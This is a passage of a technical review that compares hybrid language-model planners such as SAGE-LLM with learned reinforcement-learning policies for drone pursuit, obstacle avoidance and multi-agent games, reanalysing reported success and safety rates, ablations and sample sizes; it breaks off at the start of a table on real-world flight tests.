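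$$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) = \gamma^3\Phi_3 - \Phi_0.$$

The scores in the middle cancel, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the potential is 0 at the end. The model scores one route sensibly, and on the other it is far too enthusiastic about the first step:

| | Potentials | Discounted bonuses | Total |
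|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible scores | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0 | +0.250, +0.198, −0.648 | −0.2 |
| Misleading scores | 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0 | +0.610, −0.729, −0.081 | −0.2 |

The misleading score adds a large bonus at first, but the next steps cancel it. Both routes end up with the same total bonus, so it can't change which of them is better. Ng, Harada and Russell published the general theorem in 1999. It holds however bad the scores are, as long as they are bounded. It doesn't cover methods such as Eureka and Text2Reward, in which the language model writes the reward itself and a mistake can change which policy is best.

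The leftover term $\gamma^3\Phi_3$ shrinks to zero in a task that never ends, but in one that does end, the designer has to set the final potential to 0. Otherwise, two endings after three steps with potentials of 0.9 and 0.1 would differ by 0.58 in bonus alone. In a small numerical check by Hounwanou and colleagues, the potential is 1 everywhere, including the end, and the value of the best policy drops from 0.90 to 0.71 because the starting potential subtracts 1 and the final one adds back only 0.81. This did no harm because the task had only one ending and reaching it was already the best policy.

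A more serious gap appears when the subgoal changes. The formula in the paper uses the old subgoal for both scores in a step, but the next step starts with the new subgoal's score, so the two no longer cancel. Suppose a drone can reach its target in two steps, for a discounted reward of 0.9, or in three steps with a detour to a wall, for 0.81. The language model makes "touch the wall" the first subgoal. When the drone touches the wall, its score is 1 for the old subgoal and 0 for the new one. This leaves an extra 0.9 that no later step cancels, so the detour is worth more than the direct route. A simple fix is to use the new subgoal's score for the new state, which makes everything cancel again.

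Even with this repair, the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy for the stated reward, and that policy may be unsafe. Suppose the reward gives 1 point for catching the target and deducts 0.1 for hitting an obstacle. A policy that always catches the target but hits one obstacle on the way scores 0.9, while a policy that never hits an obstacle but catches the target 80% of the time averages 0.8. Shaping still leaves the first policy ranked higher.

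The theorem is also about the best possible policy, which training may never reach. Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that bad scores can slow learning by any amount, for example by sending the robot to explore in the wrong places. If training stops early, the policy may therefore still reflect the language model's mistakes.

They haven't yet tested how much the scores help or hurt in practice. In their small training experiment, they switched the bonus off because it would have needed about two calls to the language model at every step. The version with subgoals from a language model succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. But each version was run only three times, for 30,000 steps on a task that usually needs about 500,000. The robot didn't get past the first subgoal in any run, because the software that checked for progress looked for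 phrases such as "unlock the door" and the model had written ones such as "Move down to reach the wall".

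## Do hybrids beat learned policies against an opponent?

A pursuer can obey every safety rule and still lose its target, so a hybrid also has to chase well. In SAGE-LLM's main test, the hybrid caught about as many targets as the best learned policy and committed violations on far fewer flights. But the target in that test flew in a straight line and ignored the pursuer. Other researchers have trained policies against targets that learn to escape, and those policies are a harder standard than the ones SAGE-LLM has beaten.

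### How well learned policies chase

Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained a pursuer and an evader against each other in simulation. The pursuer carries a rigid round net and has to bring it close to the evader's centre within 10 seconds. Both drones are equally agile, and their networks control thrust and rotation directly. There are no obstacles, and each network receives the other drone's exact position. The researchers penalised the evader for leaving a smaller volume in the middle of the arena, because evaders otherwise learn to hide along the walls.

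They also tested two classical pursuers. Pure pursuit flies straight at the target's current position. Proportional navigation, a rule from missile guidance, turns faster when the direction to the target changes faster. Each pursuer flew 10,000 simulated flights against each type of target. In an arena 40 metres wide, they caught the following shares:

| Pursuer | Hovering target | Scripted evader | Learned evader |
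|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Proportional navigation | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% |
| Learned policy | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% |

The learned policy was the best pursuer against the learned evader and by far the worst against a target that didn't move. Gavin and colleagues suggest that it had probably never encountered a hovering target in training, where the evader always tried to get away. The network also has no memory, so it can't detect that a target has stayed in place and must act as if the target could flee at any moment. A hovering target survived 75.6% of flights against this pursuer, while the learned evader survived 31.9%, so an opponent who knew about the weakness could usually beat the pursuer by stopping. In an arena 8 metres wide, the problem mostly disappeared, and the learned policy caught 90.7% of hovering targets and 78.8% of learned evaders.

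A planner could help here by choosing the right pursuer for each target. If a third of targets hovered, a third followed the script and a third used the learned evader, the learned policy alone would catch 40% of them in the large arena, and proportional navigation alone would catch 72%. A planner that always picked the best of the three pursuers would catch 78%. However, recognising a hovering target takes only a speed measurement and a threshold. A language-model planner would have to do better than a rule like that to justify its delay.

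The other remedy is better training. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) had three pursuers chase one evader. Each side trained against a growing pool of frozen earlier opponents and faced the harder ones more often. This method, called prioritised fictitious self-play, keeps a policy from forgetting how to beat an old strategy while it learns to beat a new one.

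Gavin and Bronz compared several ways of training the pursuers. Pursuers trained only against a scripted evader caught it in 65.2% of flights but caught the strongest learned evader in 3.5%, mostly because they crashed. Pursuers that always trained against the latest version of their opponent caught the strongest evader in 22.5% of flights. Those trained against the pool caught it in 88.4%, and caught every other type of evader in at least 76.9%. The strongest evader came from the same training method as these last pursuers, so they may have had an advantage against its style of flying.

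The type of command also mattered. Pursuers that trained against a pool but could only command velocities caught the strongest evader in 17.7% of flights. Hybrids in which a language model sets the velocity, as it does near obstacles in Gong and Chang's system, may therefore lose some of the agility that a learned policy gets from controlling thrust and rotation, even if the model chooses the velocity perfectly.

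Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, used a similar method for one pursuer and one evader, and flew the results on real drones. If $w_j$ is a policy's success rate against opponent $j$, its challenge score is $c_j = 1 - w_j$. With $N$ opponents in the pool, the policy meets opponent $j$ in training with probability

$$p_j = \frac{0.7}{N} + 0.3\,\frac{c_j^2}{\sum_{\ell} c_\ell^2}.$$

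For example, a policy that beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time meets them in about 24%, 32% and 45% of its training flights, respectively. It trains most against the hardest opponent but never stops training against the easiest.

The researchers compared training methods by testing each method's final pursuer and evader against the final opponents from the other methods and taking the lower of the two success rates. This score averaged 0.59 for the prioritised pool, 0.40 for a pool with equal probabilities and 0.27 for training against only the latest opponent. Across 60 new starting arrangements, the scores fell to 0.44, 0.19 and 0.15. The prioritised pool still scored highest, but its policies remained sensitive to unfamiliar conditions. The pursuer again struggled with hovering targets. The training software had grouped hovering with flying in circles and figures of eight,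 so success against the moving targets reduced the practice with hovering ones. When the researchers separated the groups, the pursuer regained the ability to catch hovering targets.

They then made 42 real flights with two drones weighing about 40 grams each. The pursuer trained with the prioritised pool caught its target in 27 of its 31 flights, including 10 of 13 against learned evaders. A person steering the pursuer with velocity commands failed in all three attempts to catch the evader from the same training, though the two drones weren't equally agile. A motion-capture system tracked both drones, software on the ground sent the commands, and there were no obstacles. In Gavin and colleagues' smaller real-world test, a real pursuer chased a simulated evader for 28 seconds and caught it 7 times.

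SAGE-LLM's drone also has to avoid obstacles. The closest learned system is in *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Each pursuer converts its laser scan into a grid of obstacle distances and adds a second grid with the predicted paths of the target and the other pursuers. A neural network turns the two grids into a velocity command. The network takes about 4 milliseconds on the drone's own computer, which is easily fast enough for a control loop that runs ten times a second.

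In simulation, two pursuers with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second caught a target flying at up to 1.6 metres per second in 94% to 100% of runs, depending on the target's speed and the number of obstacles. They made up for their lower speed by trapping the target against the edge of the arena. With the target at full speed and nine obstacles, three classical methods caught it in 21% to 55% of runs. A single learned pursuer caught it in 72% of runs in that setting, but never in an empty arena, where there were no obstacles to trap it against.

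These success rates are higher than the ones against learned evaders, but the task was easier because a pursuer only had to come within 1.4 metres and the target followed a script. The drop from 65.2% to 3.5% in the three-pursuer study suggests that the policy may not do as well against a target trained to escape it. Li and colleagues also flew the system outdoors among real obstacles, with all obstacle sensing and computing on board. The pursuers surrounded the target without a collision, but they got its position from a shared tracking system rather than detecting it themselves. The researchers give no success rate for these flights.

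### Learned planners

A system can have a planner without a language model. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026) simulates a drone that has to reach a target area without being detected by enemy aircraft. One network predicts where the enemies will fly. Three others specialise in safe cruising, staying hidden and breaking through, respectively. Each specialist estimates how much better its best action is than its average action in the current situation, and the one with the largest difference takes control.

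The drone completed 88% of its missions and was exposed 0.24 times per mission on average, so at least 76% of missions had no exposure. It did better than a standard learned policy, an optimisation method and a method based on game theory. The simulation was two-dimensional, with the drone at a fixed altitude.

Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a planner for simulated dogfights with three aircraft on each side. For each aircraft, a "commander" network chooses one of three learned manoeuvre policies, which are getting into position behind an enemy, attacking and defending. The researchers first trained the manoeuvre policies against increasingly difficult opponents, ending with a mixture of earlier policies. They then froze these policies and trained the commander against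 enemies that used the same three manoeuvres in fixed proportions.

This structure is very close to a language-model planner choosing skills from a list, but the commander is much faster. Each of its choices lasts for at most 15 steps of the manoeuvre policy. If each of these is one step of the simulator, that is 0.15 seconds, and the commander could make 20 decisions while a language model took three seconds to make one. But the commander has to learn all of its tactics from simulated fights, whereas a language model starts with general knowledge and can read a newly written rule. A fair test of a hybrid would therefore compare it with a learned planner as well as a single learned policy.

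### SAGE-LLM against four learned policies

All four of the baselines in SAGE-LLM's main test use reinforcement learning. Three are familiar from the start of the report: plain DDPG, the version with a collision penalty and the primal-dual method. The fourth, MSMAR-RL, adds a strategy for recovering from danger. The first three columns of numbers are from Zhao and colleagues:

| Method | Success rate | Safe rate | Zero-danger rate | Clean catches (possible range) |
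|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 92% | 90.57% | 52% | 44–52% |
| Collision penalty | 56% | 92.93% | 60% | 16–56% |
| Primal-dual | 60% | 97.52% | 48% | 8–48% |
| MSMAR-RL | 64% | 98.29% | 80% | 44–64% |
| SAGE-LLM | 90% | 99.73% | 92% | 82–90% |

The last column uses the success and zero-danger rates to bound the share of flights that caught the target without a violation, which is the outcome an operator wants. If SAGE-LLM succeeded in 90% of flights and 92% had no violations, at least 82% must have met both conditions. For MSMAR-RL, the share is at most 64%. The hybrid therefore beats every baseline on this measure, even if the overlap between successful and violation-free flights was as unfavourable to it as possible.

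The sample size limits how much we can conclude from the differences between methods. Zhao and colleagues don't state the number of flights, but the even percentages fit 50 per method. With 100 flights per method, ten even percentages would occur by chance only about one time in a thousand. The calculations below therefore assume 50.

### Catching the target

In 50 flights per method, SAGE-LLM caught 45 targets and MSMAR-RL, the strongest of the safety-minded baselines, caught 32. If the two were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so the gain is probably real. SAGE-LLM showed no gain over DDPG, which caught 46.

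The harder question is what the catches show. A target that flies straight at constant speed doesn't require much tactical skill. Suppose it is 30 metres away and crossing at 6 metres per second, and the pursuer flies at 10 metres per second. Without obstacles, the two can meet after $t$ seconds if

$$30^2 + (6t)^2 = (10t)^2,$$

which gives 3.75 seconds and a meeting point 22.5 metres along the target's path. The drone has to go round a sphere if one is in the way, but the target will still be on the same line. This makes the test unusually kind to a slow planner, because an old prediction of the target's position stays correct.

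The test may also have differed from the baselines' training. Zhao and colleagues trained the learned policies against a dodging target, at least for their later tests. If they used the same policies here, the target behaved differently from the one in training. Gavin and colleagues' pursuer did badly against hovering targets for this reason. DDPG still succeeded 92% of the time, so this difference can't explain everything, but it could account for some of the other three baselines' low success rates.

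None of the baselines was trained against a pool of learned opponents, and none used classical guidance. The test had five stationary spheres and a target moving in a straight line, so proportional navigation with a safety filter would be a natural comparison. If it did as well as SAGE-LLM, the test would provide little evidence that pursuit needs a language model.

### Avoiding collisions

SAGE-LLM had 46 clean flights out of 50 and DDPG had 26, a difference too large to be chance. The evidence that SAGE-LLM is safer than MSMAR-RL, which had 40, is much weaker. If those two systems were equally safe, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, or 15% by Fisher's exact test. If each method actually made 100 flights, the same percentages would lower the 8% to about 1.4%, so publishing the number of flights would help a lot.

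The safe rate isn't enough to decide whether the hybrid beats the learned policy. SAGE-LLM broke the safety rule in 0.27% of time steps and MSMAR-RL in 1.71%, about six times as many. This difference is less precise than the thousands of time steps in such a test suggest, because the steps of one flight aren't independent. A drone that is too close to a sphere now will probably still be too close a moment later, so one bad flight could produce a large share of the violations.

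Even a clear safety gain for SAGE-LLM wouldn't show that the language model caused it, because the main comparison changes at least two things at once, the planner and the mathematical safety check. No baseline combines a learned policy with the same check. The ablation removes the check from SAGE-LLM but never adds it to DDPG.

The missing baseline would be easy to build. DDPG would propose a direction, and the software would test it against the five spheres and correct it if necessary. In SAGE-LLM, the check has to cover a cone of directions because the language model's instruction is vague. A learned policy outputs an exact command, so the software would have less to check and would raise fewer false alarms.

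Such a baseline should probably be safe, because the spheres don't move and the simulator provides their positions, and a control barrier function works best under those conditions. It is harder to predict how many targets it would catch. At least 40% of DDPG's flights both succeeded and broke the safety rule, and some of those catches may have depended on taking a shortcut that the filter would forbid. The drone could also get stuck behind a sphere, although a moving target helps, because the direction to it keeps changing and eventually leads the drone round the sphere.

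The published numbers don't show how well DDPG would do with the filter. If, for example, it caught 85% of targets and 95% of its flights were clean, SAGE-LLM's result would be mostly due to the safety filter, and DDPG with the filter would be the better choice because it needs less computation. If it caught only 60% because it kept getting stuck, the language model's ability to find a way round would be worth having.

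The learned systems in the other pursuit studies also crash, even though their training penalized crashes. In the three-pursuer study, a pursuer crashed in about 8% of flights even with the best training method. In the large arena of the one-on-one study, the learned pursuer crashed in 17% of flights against the learned evader and in 42% against the scripted one. These arenas contained no obstacles apart from their boundaries, and leaving the arena counted as a crash. These results support SAGE-LLM's claim that reward alone doesn't produce reliable safety. That is a reason to add a filter, but a learned policy can have one without a language model.

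### Unseen conditions

Zhao and colleagues used a layout of five spheres to build the knowledge base and train the baselines. In that layout, the target chose its evasive moves with a matrix game, a table that scores each of its possible moves against each of the pursuer's. They also tested every method in three kinds of changed scene, with spheres in random positions, a different number of spheres, or cylinders mixed in with the spheres.

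With spheres in random positions, SAGE-LLM had a success rate of 80%, a safe rate of 99.68% and a zero-danger rate of 85%. DDPG caught slightly more targets but was much less safe, as in the main test. With more obstacles, SAGE-LLM kept a relatively high success rate, while most of the safety-minded learned policies caught far fewer targets. SAGE-LLM also kept a high safe rate among the cylinders. The researchers give figures only for SAGE-LLM with random positions and show the other results in a scatter plot with error bars, so we can't repeat the calculations made above for the main test.

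The methods' ranking is encouraging because it matches the theory behind hybrids. A policy that has learned to fly around five spheres may not have learned anything useful for eight, but a language model can apply a general instruction such as "pass the nearest obstacle on the open side" to any number of them. The obstacle check should also work with more obstacles, because it calculates distances to all the obstacles it is given.

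The sample seems to be even smaller here, however. The success and zero-danger rates for random positions are multiples of 5%, which fits 20 flights. If there were 20, SAGE-LLM caught 16 targets and had a violation in 3 flights, and the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 56% to 94%. The 80% was also the best result among the six language models the researchers tried in this scene, and the other five caught between 50% and 75% of targets. A team that chose a different model could lose much of the advantage, even with the same knowledge base and safety check.

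A more basic limit is that all three of SAGE-LLM's tests change the obstacles but not how the target evades, so they don't show whether a hybrid handles an unfamiliar opponent better than a learned policy does. The baselines had trained against that style of evasion, and the knowledge base came from flights or study of the same scenario. In the studies by Gavin and Bronz and by Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, unfamiliar opponents reduced learned pursuers' performance far more than unfamiliar starting positions did. A hybrid might lose less performance if the language model can work out what the target is doing from a description, or more if the knowledge base keeps returning advice about the old target.

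### An opponent that exploits the delay

A target that knew how a hybrid works would probably exploit its slowest part. The real evaders in Sánchez Roncero and colleagues' flights reached accelerations of almost 18 metres per second squared. At that acceleration, an evader can be 15 centimetres from its straight-line predicted position, the full capture distance, in about 0.13 seconds. The learned pursuer received new commands 50 times a second, so it could respond within that time. A language model that takes half a second or more to respond is too slow to take part in the final approach.

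The planner could still decide which target to chase or when to change tactics, but an opponent can exploit those decisions too. For example, the target could turn left, wait until the hybrid commits to cutting it off on that side, and then turn right. If the planner needs three seconds for each decision, the hybrid will follow the wrong plan for those three seconds. A learned policy under the planner might correct for this if it is allowed to ignore an outdated instruction, but it would then be making some of the planner's decisions as well.

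Whether SAGE-LLM has this weakness depends partly on whether its simulator pauses while the language model computes an answer. The main text doesn't specify this or give the model's response times. If the simulator pauses, even a very slow planner has no disadvantage, and the results against the evading target would be better than a real drone could achieve. A researcher could check this by repeating the tests and keeping the target moving while the model computes.

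In their pursuit game, Acharya and colleagues compared language models with fixed rules but not with a learned planner, so their results don't show whether hybrids beat learned policies.

A better comparison would change only the planner. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) sets out such a design for defending computer networks. The first version has a planner and an executor that both learned by reinforcement learning. The second replaces the planner with a language model that has had no training on the task. It keeps the same learned executor, reward and interval between plans, so any difference between these two versions must come from the planner. A third version uses language models for both jobs.

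The same design would suit the air-combat system by Selmonaj and colleagues. Researchers could replace its commander with a language model and keep the three manoeuvre policies, with an identical safety filter on the commands in both versions. They would then have to train the enemy against each finished system, because an opponent that has never met the hybrid cannot have learned its weaknesses. In the three-pursuer study, training against a stronger and more varied set of opponents raised the catch rate from 3.5% to 88.4%, and there is no reason to think hybrids are an exception.

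## Which part of the hybrid makes the difference?

SAGE-LLM combines a language model, a knowledge base, a safety check and a learned pursuit policy. Its lead over the learned policies could come from any of these parts, or from dividing the job between them. Researchers usually investigate this with an ablation, removing one part at a time and repeating the test.

### Removing parts of SAGE-LLM

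Zhao and colleagues removed the safety check, then the knowledge base, then both. The language model stayed in every version. The last column is calculated from their success and zero-danger rates, as in the earlier comparison with learned policies:

| Version | Success rate | Safe rate | Zero-danger rate | Clean catches (possible range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check and knowledge base | 80% | 99.68% | 85% | 65–80% |
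| Check only | 55% | 99.05% | 90% | 45–55% |
| Knowledge base only | 70% | 97.12% | 45% | 15–45% |
| Neither | 50% | 98.81% | 60% | 10–50% |

The full system has the most catches without a violation, even if its successful flights and its violation-free flights overlapped as little as possible. Its figures match those from the test with spheres in random positions, so the ablation probably used that scene. As in that test, the percentages are consistent with 20 flights per version, so the calculations below assume 20.

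The check accounts for most of the safety. It raised the number of clean flights from 9 to 17 with the knowledge base and from 12 to 18 without it. In total, 35 of 40 flights were clean with the check and 21 of 40 without it. If the check made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 0.1% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

However, the check also determines which controller flies the drone, because a failed check activates the avoidance controller. The main text doesn't explain what activates that controller when there is no check. If nothing does, the versions without the check also flew without the avoidance controller, and its absence may explain part of the difference in results.

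The knowledge base appears to help the drone catch its target. Catches rose from 11 to 16 with the check and from 10 to 14 without it. Across both comparisons, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the benefit is likely but not certain. Zhao and colleagues credit the knowledge base with raising success from 50% to about 80%, but the more successful version also had the check. The knowledge base alone added 25 percentage points with the check and 20 without it.

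They also argue that a system with only the check is too cautious, because it caught fewer targets than the full system. But the full system also had the knowledge base. Adding the check to a system with neither part raised success from 50% to 55%, so there is no sign here that caution reduced the number of targets caught.

They also claim that the knowledge base encourages risky flying when there is no check. This could be true, since advice on how to intercept a target might lead a drone to fly closer to the spheres. But the evidence is 9 clean flights with the knowledge base against 12 without it, and a gap of at least three flights would occur by chance more than half the time. The safe rate also fell by 1.69 percentage points. If the flights were equally long, that is about a third of one flight, so a single drone that stayed too close to a sphere could have caused the whole drop. With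 the check on, the safe rate was higher with the knowledge base than without it.

The bottom row may weaken the case for hybrids the most. With neither addition, the language model and the pursuit policy caught half of their targets. In the test with random positions, DDPG, which uses no language model, caught slightly more than the full system's 80%. So putting a language model above a learned policy may have greatly reduced the catch rate, and the two additions may then have raised it again. The comparison is loose because the pursuit policy inside SAGE-LLM may differ from the DDPG baseline. But every version in the ablation includes the language model, so the ablation can't show that the model helps.

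### Changing the language model

Zhao and colleagues also ran the full system with six different language models, again with the spheres in random positions:

| Language model | Zero-danger rate | Unsafe time steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 85% | 0.32% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 | 85% | 0.29% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 80% | 0.49% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32b | 70% | 0.87% | 75% |
| Qwen3-235b | 70% | 0.89% | 70% |
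| Qwen3-8b | 65% | 1.45% | 50% |

They conclude that success depends on the size of the model but safety doesn't, and that SAGE-LLM can provide "provable safety for models of any size". The safe rate does stay above 98.5%. But from Qwen-max to Qwen3-8b, the share of flights with a violation rises from 15% to 35%, and the share of unsafe time steps rises from 0.32% to 1.45%. (Their text gives Qwen3-8b a zero-danger rate of 60% instead of the table's 65%, which would make the contrast larger.)

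With 20 flights per model, clean flights fell from 17 to 13, and chance would produce a gap that large about 27% of the time. The test is therefore too small to show whether safety depends on the model. The fall in catches from 16 to 10 is somewhat stronger evidence of a difference between models, since chance would produce a gap that large about 10% of the time. The five larger models each made between 14 and 16 catches, so the claimed link between model size and success depends almost entirely on the smallest model's result.

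Across the two tables, switching to a small model seems to have done about as much harm as removing both of the paper's main contributions, the check and the knowledge base. With both parts, Qwen3-8b had a success rate of 50%, a safe rate of 98.55% and a zero-danger rate of 65%. The version with neither part scored 50%, 98.81% and 60%. It probably used Qwen-max, since the full system's figures in the ablation are the same as Qwen-max's.

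This result is unsurprising given SAGE-LLM's design. Its check only accepts or rejects the planner's instruction, and after a rejection, a language model steers the drone away from the hazard. A weaker model would probably have more instructions rejected and then do worse at avoiding obstacles. A filter on the final command, by contrast, would protect the drone regardless of the language model's output.

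### A language model against hand-written rules

A study from the video game company Electronic Arts, *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of what a language-model planner adds. It is based on thousands of matches instead of 20 flights. The researchers built a game in which two teams of two fight over a zone placed at random in an arena. A team wins by occupying the zone for a total of 8 seconds. When a player dies, the team loses half its progress and the player returns to the game. If neither team wins within 60 seconds, the match is a draw.

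The hybrid has four skills, each a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning for 10 million steps with its own reward. Navigate goes to the zone, Combat fights visible enemies, Secure defends the zone from inside, and Retreat fetches a health pickup. Gemma 3 27B, an open language model, picks a skill for each player about twice a second. Software gives the model labels that describe the game, such as low health or a nearby enemy, and the model outputs two numbers. The skill networks act 12.5 times a second, so each choice of skill lasts for about six actions.

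One rival was a hand-written behaviour tree. A player retreats if its health is low, defends the zone if it is in or near it, fights if it sees an enemy, and otherwise heads for the zone. The other rival was a single learned policy that had to learn the whole game without separate skills. Each pairing played 1,000 matches:

| Pairing | First team won | Second team won | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid against single policy | 67.0% | 19.2% | 13.8% |
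| Behaviour tree against single policy | 72.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% |
| Behaviour tree against hybrid | 51.5% | 46.4% | 2.1% |

The hybrid easily beat the single learned policy, but the behaviour tree, which has no language model, beat that policy by a wider margin and won more of its matches against the hybrid. The hybrid's win over the learned policy is therefore not strong evidence for language-model planners. Similarly, in the earlier pursuit game by Acharya and colleagues, simple fixed rules prevented breaches better than three of the five language models.

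Hösch and colleagues call the hybrid and the tree "statistically equivalent" because the difference between them wasn't significant (p = 0.103). If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. That is too often to rule out equality by the usual 5% standard, but it doesn't show that the two are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the tree's lead runs from about −1 to +11 percentage points, so the tree could be slightly worse than the hybrid or clearly better.

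To show equivalence, researchers must decide beforehand how large a difference they would ignore, and the whole interval must fall within that limit. This interval would not fit within a limit of 5 points either way. Significance also depends on the number of matches. If the same percentages had come from 1,500 matches, the p-value would be about 0.046 and the tree would count as significantly better. If a non-significant difference were enough to show equivalence, SAGE-LLM with and without its knowledge base would also count as equivalent, because 16 catches against 11 gives a p-value of about 0.18.

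### Was the single policy a fair opponent?

The single policy had several disadvantages unrelated to language models. Each of its players received 20 numbers about its own situation, such as its health and the direction of the zone. The language model also received the teammate's health and the team's progress towards winning, and the tree had access to the same information. Without the team's progress as an input, a player couldn't decide to take a risk because its team needed only one more second in the zone.

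The single policy also trained for fewer steps, 30 million compared with 40 million for the four skills together. All five networks were the same size, so the single policy had to learn the whole game with a network no larger than the one that only learned to retreat.

The single policy may also have learned the wrong priorities from its reward. A kill earned 3 points and a win earned 10, so four kills were worth more than winning the match. The policy killed about two opponents for every death, the best ratio of the three teams, but lost most of its matches. Players in the user study noticed that it tended to shoot from a distance instead of going to the zone. A different reward might have fixed this without division into skills.

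Older evidence suggests that a hierarchy can outperform a single policy mainly because of how it trains. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied a simulated four-legged robot that had to find its way through a maze or push blocks. Two-level agents, with a learned planner above a learned controller, did well, while single policies made almost no progress. But when a single policy was trained on experience that a two-level agent had collected, it did about as well as the two-level agent in three of the four tasks.

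In experiments by Nachum and colleagues, the hierarchy helped mainly by improving exploration, which produced more useful experience to learn from. When they gave single policies simpler exploration methods inspired by hierarchy, those policies performed competitively. They also point out that if a policy can observe everything relevant, a hierarchy has no advantage in principle, because a policy that decides afresh at every step can already be optimal. Their planners were learned networks, not language models, but the finding suggests that a better-trained single policy could close much of the gap in the Electronic Arts game, though it would probably also need the missing information about the team.

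### The tree, the hybrid and human opponents

The match between the tree and the hybrid doesn't fully isolate the planner's effect either. Hösch and colleagues write that both use the same four skills, but they also describe the tree as having rule-based controls. The tree's players hit with 96% of their shots, while the hybrid's players fired about three times as many and hit with 32%. Different choices about when to fight could explain some of this gap, but it would be surprisingly large if both sides' players ran the same networks. The tree may instead carry out the skills with hand-written movement code, in which case the match compares two whole systems.

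Hösch and colleagues suggest reasons the hybrid didn't win. The language model has no information about how well a skill is going, and it sometimes switches too early. A skill can also start in a situation that wasn't in its training, because the previous skill left the player there. A drone that switches from pursuit to avoidance at high speed could have the same problem.

The order changed when the opponents were people. Fifteen participants played against all three systems. The hybrid won 23 of its 90 matches (25.6%), the tree 12 of 90 (13.3%) and the single policy 1 of 90 (1.1%). If the matches were independent, the hybrid's lead over the tree would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The same 15 people played all the matches, so they weren't fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests.

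One explanation is that people learn their opponents' habits. Several participants noticed that the tree's players always went for a health pickup at the same level of health, and a person who knows this can wait for them at the pickup. Software that doesn't adapt during a match can't exploit such a habit, so being predictable doesn't hurt the tree against the hybrid. The language model switched between skills in more varied ways. Nine of the 15 participants chose its team as the most human-like, and some of them said it seemed to adapt or had no obvious pattern.

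This would be an advantage in a pursuit, where the target may also learn. But participants also described the hybrid's players as jumping around and hard to hit, and some complained that the tree's players stood still under fire. These are differences in movement, which comes from the skills, not the language model. Testing a tree that directs the hybrid's learned skills would show how much of the advantage against people comes from the planner.

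### Splitting the task into skills

The two systems that beat the single policy both divide the game into four skills, but only one of these systems uses a language model. Much of the hybrid's advantage may therefore come from the division into skills. Each skill has a short, clear goal, so reinforcement learning can train it quickly, and the planner only has to choose among four options.

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of skills by keeping the language model the same and changing the actions it could choose from. It used NetHack, a dungeon game in which a run can last tens of thousands of turns and one mistake can end it. In one version, the model picked every basic move, such as a step or a kick. In the other, it picked from 78 skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster, which the researchers had written as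 short programs.

The skills raised average progress through the game from 0.69% to 1.98% across 14 language models. They also cut the cost of running the models by 86%, because one choice covered many moves. In seven smaller tasks, they raised GPT-5's success rate by an average of 55 percentage points. Training didn't make up for missing skills. Llama-3.1-8B reached an average dungeon level of 1.46 after reinforcement learning with basic moves, but 2.48 with skills and no training.

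These results support the view that much of the hybrid's performance comes from its skills, but the planner still matters. The more expensive models generally reached deeper levels when they had skills, but got hardly any further than cheap ones with only basic moves. A better planner may therefore need good skills to improve results, which would also fit the drop in SAGE-LLM's success with the smallest model.

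### What is left for the language model

Even if ordinary rules can choose among skills just as well, a language model might save engineers the work of writing those rules. Hösch and colleagues overstate this benefit when they say that their hybrid performs well "without manual rule engineering". Their prompt tells the model to fight only when an enemy is visible, to retreat only when health is critical and a pickup is available, and to have one player fight outside while the other holds the zone. These are much the same rules as the tree's, written in English instead of code. People also set the thresholds behind the labels, such as the one that makes health "low" at a third or less.

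Writing rules in English may still be quicker, and the model can fill gaps between them. But the study didn't measure how much work either version took or test the model without the tactical advice. It's also unclear how much the language model adds in SAGE-LLM, because the knowledge base already links scenes to strategies and strategies to control settings. It would be useful to compare SAGE-LLM with a program that follows those links without a language model.

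A language model's advantage is clearest when no existing rule or skill covers the situation. In one of Cupiał and colleagues' NetHack games, GPT-5 was in a vault and a guard demanded that it drop its gold, but none of the 78 skills could do that. After several useless attempts with skills, the model used basic moves to drop the gold and walk out, then went back to the skills. A behaviour tree would have needed a rule for that vault. NetHack pauses until the player moves, so the failed attempts did little harm, but a drone closing on an obstacle would have to find the answer before it ran out of room to brake.

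## What has been shown outside simulation?

A real drone must cope with noisy sensors, wind and dropped radio links, as well as the planner's delay. Several hybrids have flown on real hardware, and most of the reported flights succeeded. But researchers usually flew them slowly, indoors and only a few times, and there seems to be no published flight test of a hybrid against an opponent that adapts.

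### Three indoor tests

*FM-Planner* (Xiao, Tsao and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write a route around four obstacles for a small racing drone. Cai and colleagues used LLM-Land, the landing system in which a language model sets the safety buffer, to fly a drone past a life-sized manikin on a chair. Park and colleagues tested selective recovery, in which the drone calls a remote language model only when it seems stuck. They used a Crazyflie, a tiny quadcopter, and blocked its way to the goal.

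| Test | Where the language model ran | Time per answer | Reported flights with the model | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
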